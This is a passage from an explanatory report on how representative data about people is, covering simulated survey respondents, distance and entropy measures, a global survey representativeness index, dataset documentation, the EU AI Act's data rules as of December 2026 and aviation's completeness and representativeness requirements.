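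A correction for the whole population can also make estimates for a subgroup more biased. Tigre and Souto report that when Krsteski and co-workers corrected simulated answers in this way, bias fell by 45 per cent for non-Hispanic White people but rose by 59 per cent for women. Researchers therefore need a separate validation sample for each group they want to report on.

Non-response also remains a problem when real people are interviewed. Tigre and Souto tested a correction that requires a record of who was invited and who answered. In their simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 if either the model of who responds or the model of how people answer was correct. When willingness to respond depended on the missing answers themselves, the bias rose to about 0.23, and the 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true value.

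### Where survey organisations stand

Companies such as Qualtrics and Verasight have begun to offer simulated panels, according to Ma and colleagues. Established polling organisations have been more cautious. Pew Research Center (2026) stated in July that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion, and that it has experimented with simulated answers only to learn about them. In September it published *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*, which *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cites. Verian, a survey company, says that simulated samples cannot replace real answers in social research. Both Verian, which makes its money by collecting real answers, and the sellers of simulated panels have a commercial interest in promoting their own methods.

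The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the profession's main body in the United States, set up a task force on the use of AI in surveys, with members from polling organisations, universities, the Census Bureau and technology companies. The task force produced Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues' *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). The association's council accepted the report, but the opinions in it are the authors' own.

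Some uses need less accuracy than a poll. Lam and colleagues consider simulated respondents suitable for suggesting hypotheses and trying out the wording of questions before interviews begin. If a simulated respondent misreads a question, the researcher can reword it, which does little harm even if real respondents would have understood the original.

Pew accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but considers it a core principle of polling to ask real people for their views. Its objection would therefore apply even to a perfect simulation. The principle matters most when a government uses a poll to decide what to do, because the people affected then have a claim to be asked, and much less when a company is choosing the colour of a package.

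## Whether representativity can be measured and required

A government that uses data about people to make decisions can require the data to be representative, but inspectors then need a way to check whether it is. Statisticians can measure how closely a dataset matches a population and how much of the population's variety it contains. The two kinds of measure can rank the same datasets in opposite orders, and neither detects differences in traits that nobody recorded.

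### Distance and diversity

In a hypothetical town, 80 per cent of adults are under 65, and women make up half of each age group. Three researchers interview 100 people each.

| | Younger women | Younger men | Older women | Older men | Distance from town | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | – | 3.3 |
| Sample A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Sample B | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
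| Sample C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

The distance in the table is the total variation distance. If *p*_i is a group's share of the sample and *q*_i its share of the population,

distance = ½ × Σ |*p*_i − *q*_i|

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the sample that the researcher would have to replace to match the population. In sample B, each of the four groups is 10 percentage points too large or too small, so the distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

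Samples A and B both contain 50 women and 20 older people. An inspector who compared only these totals with the town's would pass both, although sample B has no older men. Suppose half of the town's older men feel lonely and a tenth of everyone else does. The true rate is then 14 per cent, but while sample A gives 14 per cent on average, sample B gives 10. Weighting sample B by sex and age separately would not change its estimate, because both totals already match the town's.

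If the people interviewed in each group are typical of it, an average can be wrong by at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. For sample B, the limit is 0.2 × 40, or 8 points.

For coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest Shannon entropy, which is highest when all groups are equally common:

entropy = −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i

The last column of the table converts entropy into the number of equally common groups that would be just as diverse. Sample C scores 4, the maximum, so it has the best coverage of the three, but it is also the farthest from the town's real makeup. Entropy does not depend on sample size, so four people, one from each group, would also score 4. A coverage requirement therefore needs a minimum number of people per group as well.

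The total variation distance does not reflect how far off a sample's values are. If a tenth of a sample is aged 30 but should be 40, the distance is 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if those people should be 80. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of the sample that has to move by how far it has to move, using the moves that make the total as small as possible. It is 1 year in the first case and 5 years in the second.

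This works only for traits with a meaningful scale. In their census experiment, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report a Wasserstein distance of 3.7 hours for the density sample's weekly working hours, which is easy to interpret, and 1.3 for its racial makeup. If every pair of races were one unit apart, the distance could not exceed 1. The calculation therefore seems to have treated the census's code numbers for races as quantities, in which case renumbering the races would change the result.

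### Why nobody can check a full match

With ten yes-or-no traits instead of two, the table would have 1,024 cells. Suppose all the combinations are equally common and a researcher draws a perfect random sample of 1,000 people. Chance alone will leave about 385 cells empty and produce a total variation distance of about 0.38, so an inspector would have trouble telling a small bias from random variation.

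A random sample of 100,000 would bring the distance down to about 0.04. But the inspector would also need to know the population share of each of the 1,024 combinations, and few censuses record ten traits that matter for a given question. Checking the traits two at a time is more practical, since it takes only 45 small tables. However, a sample that matches the population on every pair of traits can still be wrong on combinations of three, just as sample B is right on sex and age separately but wrong on the two together.

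### An index for international surveys

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) proposes a score for surveys that claim to represent the world's population. The index is 1 minus the total variation distance between the sample and the population, so a perfect match scores 1. Its most detailed version compares a sample with United Nations figures for 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age. Other versions combine country with religion, or with urban or rural residence.

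They applied it to seven waves of Global Dialogues, which recruits people online to ask about AI, and seven waves of the World Values Survey, which draws random samples within countries.

| Average per wave | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,075 | 57,600 |
| Countries | 59 | 40 |
| Index for country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Index for country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 |
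| Effective sample size | 189 | 5,695 |

The World Values Survey scores lower despite including over fifty times as many people, mainly because it reaches fewer countries. Regional surveys do better against their own regions. Afrobarometer, which covers 39 African countries, scores 0.53, and the Latin American survey Latinobarómetro scores 0.48.

A representativity score depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the population. Global Dialogues scores 0.99 on gender, 0.83 on continent, 0.60 on country and 0.34 on country, gender and age together. Its organisers could truthfully report any of these scores, so a funder who required a minimum score without specifying the categories would probably be given the one for gender.

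The number of people interviewed also limits the score. Hadfield and Konya simulated the best possible samples and found that a sample of 1,000 people could score at most 0.79 on the most detailed version, and a sample of 100 only 0.43. Global Dialogues achieved about 43 per cent of the maximum possible score. Hadfield and Konya class scores above 0.8 as "excellent", a level that no sample of 1,000 could reach on this version.

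The index also penalises over-representing a group as much as under-representing it. If a group makes up 20 per cent of a population, a sample in which it makes up 5 per cent scores 0.85, and so does one in which it makes up 35 per cent. After weighting, however, 1,000 interviews give an effective sample size of about 680 in the first case and 910 in the second, because each person from an under-represented group has to stand for more people. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend reporting the effective sample size beside the index. The effective sample size covers only the groups a survey reached, so the World Values Survey's figure of 5,695 doesn't account for people in the countries the survey left out.

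Both numbers describe who is in a sample by country, age and so on. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high score can still mislead if the people who answer are unusual for their group. The Census Bureau's weighted vaccination survey, for example, would have scored well on age, sex, race and education, but its estimate was badly wrong. The index is still useful for finding gaps in a sample and for exposing exaggerated claims of global coverage.

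### What dataset authors report

People who create machine learning datasets rarely publish such scores. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that the preference for coverage in dataset papers from 2021 was strongest at ICCV, a computer vision conference, where 84 per cent of 32 papers used representativity to mean coverage and 31 per cent used it to mean a miniature of the population. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the figures for 108 papers were 61 and 14 per cent.

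Some claims that a dataset is a miniature of its population are hard to believe. One collection of animal photographs has many images of a few families and few of most others. Its creators wrote that this reflects "the true distribution of animals in the wild", but the number of photographs also depends on how much people like to photograph each animal. Two-thirds of the data in a collection of European churches came from four countries, and its creators were more careful, warning that this probably reflected how active Wikipedia's local volunteers were. At NeurIPS, 38 per cent of papers discussed selective forces, mostly to admit that their data were not representative.

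All the NeurIPS papers and 30 of the 32 ICCV papers described how the authors collected their data, so readers can usually find out where a dataset came from. It is harder to find out which population the dataset is supposed to represent.

The NeurIPS organisers recommended a form called a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and co-workers designed for datasets. Dataset creators use it to explain why they made the dataset and whether it is a sample from a larger set. If it is, they also explain how they drew the sample, whether it is representative, how they checked this and, if it is not representative, why not. The question about representativity includes "geographic coverage" as an example. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard think this may have encouraged authors to consider coverage, but they mention the recommendation only for NeurIPS, and coverage was even more popular at ICCV.

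Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would add questions under three headings:

- Purpose: what is the dataset for, which population should it represent, and how will people use an AI system built on it?
- Sampling: did the authors aim for reflection, coverage or typical representatives, and what exactly did they do? Another team should be able to repeat it.
- Evaluation: are the data representative, or at least good enough, for that purpose? Authors should answer with a measure that fits their aim and list the known gaps.

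These questions would make vague claims harder to write. An author who claims coverage would have to report something like entropy or the number of people in each group, and a reader could recalculate it. But authors can still answer the questions badly. The unsupported claim that a set of Wikipedia questions was representative, for example, appeared in a datasheet.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

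European law goes further than a voluntary form. Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The article ties this to the system's intended purpose, so the same dataset can be good enough for one product but not another. It also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system will be used, and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. For example, a company that trained a hiring tool on applications to Paris banks would have trouble justifying selling it to farms in Romania.

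These clauses don't specify whether the data should have the same proportions as the population or include enough people from every group. The clause about the people affected could support either reading. A test set with the same proportions as a hospital's patients may include too few people with very dark skin to show whether the system works for them. A company using the first reading could consider this test set sufficient, and an inspector using the second could disagree.

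Companies often need sensitive data to find out whether a system fails for a minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data, including information on ethnicity, religion, health and political opinions. The AI Act makes an exception, which has been in a new Article 4a since July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

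The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A polling company could therefore rely on it to look for bias in a model that is not subject to Article 10, if it could show that it needed the data. The strict conditions may discourage this. James Davenport, who leads the working group drafting the European standard on datasets, asked in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* how one could standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

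### Which population studies the Act leaves out

Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists hiring, education, biometric identification and migration among the high-risk uses. Products that already need outside approval under safety law, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

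Most systems that study populations are not on the list. A model that estimates vaccination rates, a map of average wealth and a simulated opinion poll describe groups and are not used to make decisions about particular people. The Act also exempts AI made solely for scientific research, one of the "research carve-outs" mentioned in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

Whether the Act classes a system as high-risk depends on how it is used. A wealth map would probably count as high-risk if a public authority used it to decide which households qualify for benefits. The same map in a statistical yearbook would not, even if ministers later relied on the yearbook to divide a budget between regions. The Act's data rules do not apply to the yearbook map, although errors in it can affect more people than errors in a hiring tool.

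### The position in December 2026

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. Its requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

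The standards matter because the Act leaves the technical details to them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. Companies may also show compliance in other ways.

Two draft standards are directly relevant to representativity. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes prEN 18284, which will define metrics and methods for assessing datasets, including their representativeness. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes prEN 18283, which covers bias in data and models.

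In October 2025, the European standards organisations decided to speed up the work and have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, still listed both drafts as under development in July 2026. A related standard on quality management had already come out.

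Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the hard choices to companies. If the dataset standard does the same, it will specify how a company should choose and record a measure of representativity, but not what score is enough.

### A tighter definition in aviation

Engineers who test safety-critical systems have to care about proportions because a model's measured accuracy depends on the mix of test data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats better than dogs. It scores 94 per cent if nine-tenths of the test pictures show cats and 86 per cent if nine-tenths show dogs. A buyer who has been promised a certain accuracy therefore needs to know which mix the seller assumed.

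The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with this in its guidance by asking for two separate properties, completeness and representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this guidance, data are complete if they span the conditions in which the system should operate, and representative if they follow the distribution that the developer has prescribed for those conditions. EASA thus uses "representative" only for reflection and "complete" for coverage.

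The guidance also names statistical tests that developers could use, including the chi-squared test, which compares the number of records in each category with the number expected. Stefani and colleagues found this test unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose the target is an even split between two conditions and the data are split 51 to 49. With 1,000 records, the test statistic is 0.4, well below the usual limit of 3.84. The same mismatch, which is probably harmless, gives a statistic of 4 with 10,000 records, so the data fail unless the developer discards some of them.

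They prefer measures of the size of the mismatch, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *q*_i log(*q*_i / *p*_i)

EASA sets no limits, so they suggest their own, from "excellent" below 0.05 to "fail" at 0.5 or more. The formula gives infinity if a category is empty, so they treat each empty category as if it held one record in a million. This gives the four groups in sample B a divergence of about 1.1, well above the threshold for "fail". If the assumed share were one in a thousand, the divergence would be about 0.4, which counts only as "poor".

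Stefani and colleagues compare each condition separately with its target, so they would not calculate this figure for the four groups. Sample B would score a perfect 0 on both sex and age. It would fail EASA's completeness requirement, which applies to pairs of conditions, because it has no older men. But a sample with 31 younger women, 49 younger men, 19 older women and 1 older man could pass both checks if a single case were enough to count a pair as present.

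Aviation's definition is still much easier to test than the AI Act's, because the developer must state a target distribution and explain its source. Aircraft engineers can also simulate thousands of near-collisions to fill a gap in their data. For data about people, a census can supply the target distribution for the traits it records, but researchers cannot produce more answers from people who refuse to take part.

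### What an auditor could test

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance with the AI Act, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. An outside auditor could still check specific claims. If a company names its target population and the combinations of traits that matter, the auditor can recalculate the distances and count the people in each group. If the company says it drew a random sample, the auditor can ask for the sampling frame and the response rate.

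The auditor cannot test whether data are "sufficiently representative" from that phrase alone, because the answer depends on which measure the company picks. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 measures of data quality for medical AI and provides decision trees for choosing among them. The trees should make choices easier to defend, but the paper's categories show how broadly "representativeness" can be applied. They include dataset size as an aspect of it, although a huge self-selected dataset can be less accurate than answers from a few hundred randomly chosen people. The meaning of a measure can also depend on its use, since high entropy is good when it describes the variety of people in a sample but bad when it describes how unpredictable a set of measurement errors is.

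Representativity is harder to assess when a company builds on someone else's language model. Punzi and colleagues consider a hiring tool that uses another company's model, without further training, to read CVs and score applicants. The tool's maker is responsible for compliance but may be unable to see what text the model was trained on. An auditor who examined the maker's own test data would not learn whose writing influenced the scores.

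For such systems, the Act's documentation rules may be more useful than Article 10. They require providers to report accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers often balance their test data on one trait at a time, which can leave too few Black women, for example, even if the numbers of Black people and of women are right. An auditor can detect such gaps by counting the people with each combination of traits.

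An auditor with enough access could go further and draw a random validation sample of each group where the system is used. This would test the model's performance directly, whatever data it was trained on. It would take more work than reading a datasheet, and it works only where someone can find out the correct answers. That is difficult for a hiring tool, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.
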